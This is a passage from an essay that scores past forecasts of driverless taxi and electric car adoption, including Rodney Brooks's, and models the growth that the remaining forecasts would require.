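| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not due. Waymo serves about 15. |
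| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Too late by about eight years. |
| Electric cars reach 30% of sales | 2027 | Almost certainly right. They are at about a tenth. |

Brooks's first prediction would be slightly wrong if the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo opened in 2020, count as a major city. Otherwise his forecasts were much closer than those of Ford, Tesla or the Rocky Mountain Institute. He reasoned that a demonstration proves very little about a product, and that old cars, roads and habits take decades to replace.

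Brooks's method gives him an advantage, because "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if something happens early, and new technology is more often late than early. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record so far but would have told people nothing. Brooks's dates are useful because many of them were close enough that they could have been wrong.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxi customers would not be able to choose their own pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's customers in San Francisco can already do this within a limited area, though they sometimes have to walk to or from a safe stopping place. In his scorecard of 1 January 2026, Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed since his prediction. In 2018 it meant a car that needed no human help after it received its destination, but people now monitor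 the deployed cars remotely and sometimes send them instructions.

The need for remote help is a weak defence of the 2032 date, although Brooks is right that it matters, particularly for costs and for what happens when many cars need it at once. In California in the summer of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted at about 4 stops for every 100 rides, so at least about 96% of rides involved no such stop. Most people in 2018 would have described a ride across San Francisco with nobody in the driving seat as a driverless taxi ride.

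Other sceptics have made similar mistakes. Underwood's experts, who expected driverless taxis to arrive last, overlooked how useful one would be even if it served only part of a single city. Sceptics were even more wrong about electric cars. A quarter of the world's car buyers now choose one, though careful modellers expected them to remain a niche product until 2050.

### What would the remaining claims need?

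Several well-known claims are about years still to come. The table shows the annual growth needed from late 2026 for each to come true, starting from the fleets and mileage above. The calculation for Fulton and colleagues' 25% of sales is based on the American market and on the assumption that companies added about 3,000 robotaxis there in the past year.

| Claim | Due | Growth needed each year |
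|---|---|---|
| RethinkX: 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | 11-fold |
| Fulton and colleagues: up to 25% of new cars | 2030 | 6-fold |
| Sadat Lavasani Bozorg: 1.3 million autonomous cars sold in the US | 2030 | 4-fold |
| Waymo: a fleet of 20,000 | end of 2027 | 4-fold |
| Johnson and Walker: 70% of the US market | 2035 | 2.8-fold |
| IEEE's members: up to 75% of cars | 2040 | 2.1-fold |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis, from Musk's pay package | 2035 | 2.1-fold |
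| Morgan Stanley: a million robotaxis in China | 2035 | 1.8-fold |

Robotaxi services have recently grown by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5 a year. Hubbard reports that Waymo's rides in California in September were up 50% on the year before, and its mileage there roughly doubled. WeRide's robotaxi fleet grew by 26% in one quarter, a rate that would make it 2.5 times as large after a year. The world's fleet more than doubled in 2025 and will double again in 2026 if Waymo and Pony.ai meet their targets for December.

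The three claims for 2030 are therefore out of reach unless something changes abruptly. For Morgan Stanley's estimate, which *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) quotes, companies would have to keep growing for nine years at about the rate they have already achieved. The American fleet turns over too slowly to reach IEEE's 75% at any growth rate, even though that figure seems to require little more than a doubling each year.

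### Is a later S-curve plausible?

The early part of an S-curve always looks flat, so a share of 0.007% does not prove that autonomous cars will stay rare. Electric cars also had a tiny share in 2012. To see what a later curve might look like, take the 80% ceiling that Johnson and Walker used, start from 0.007% of American miles in mid-2026 and vary only the early growth rate:

| Early growth | 1% of miles | 10% of miles | 40% of miles |
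|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2039 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Doubling every year | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Tripling every year | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |

If robotaxis keep doubling, the 70% that the Rocky Mountain Institute forecast for 2035 would arrive in about 2043. An eight-year delay would be a much smaller error than the present gap suggests.

The hardest question in 2018 was whether a car could drive itself through a busy city without a human aboard, and Waymo has now shown that it can in more than a dozen places. Each new city seems to take less work than the one before. Waymo took about four years to open its second metropolitan area, then opened several in 2026 alone. The safety record is also starting to save money on insurance. Pony.ai pays about 40% as much to insure a car as an ordinary taxi owner does, down from about 50% in 2025.

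Companies are also finding cheaper ways to develop the software. Baidu's new simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, which the company equates to about three years of road tests by one car. Simulated tests are useful only if the simulator is realistic, and its designers may not have thought of the situations that matter most. But a company can simulate a rare event thousands of times instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. Carmakers are also preparing to build more robotaxis, and Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" for Waymo.

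These growth rates become harder to sustain as the fleet grows. One contract with a carmaker can double a fleet of 12,000, but not a fleet of 10 million. In the steepest year of the doubling curve, American operators would have to add about 9 million robotaxis, more than half the number of cars Americans now buy in a year. On the tripling curve, they would have to add over 14 million, or about 90% of that number. The tripling curve is therefore close to impossible, and the doubling curve would require most of the car industry to change what it builds within a few years.

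Growth in Waymo's largest market already looks less steady than an S-curve would suggest. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in California in September were only about 8% above their April peak, although Waymo had more cars. Rides were up 50% on the previous September, which is a fair comparison, but most of that growth came before the spring. Waymo's temporary withdrawal from freeways, which lasted more than two months, caused some of the slowdown. Rides may also jump again in the new areas that Californian regulators approved in August, so one slow summer is weak evidence about the longer trend.

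A more basic doubt is whether robotaxis can win over car owners. They have grown so far mainly by competing with Uber and Lyft, at similar or higher fares, in the parts of cities where people already hail rides. That market could support a fleet many times the present size, but it is small compared with private car use. A robotaxi company that won all of it could grow further only by persuading people to sell their cars. Sales of colour televisions, which Johnson and Walker chose as their comparison, did not depend on such a change of habit, because nearly every household that bought one already watched television. Robotaxi companies would have to cut fares well below today's before anyone could tell whether car owners will switch.
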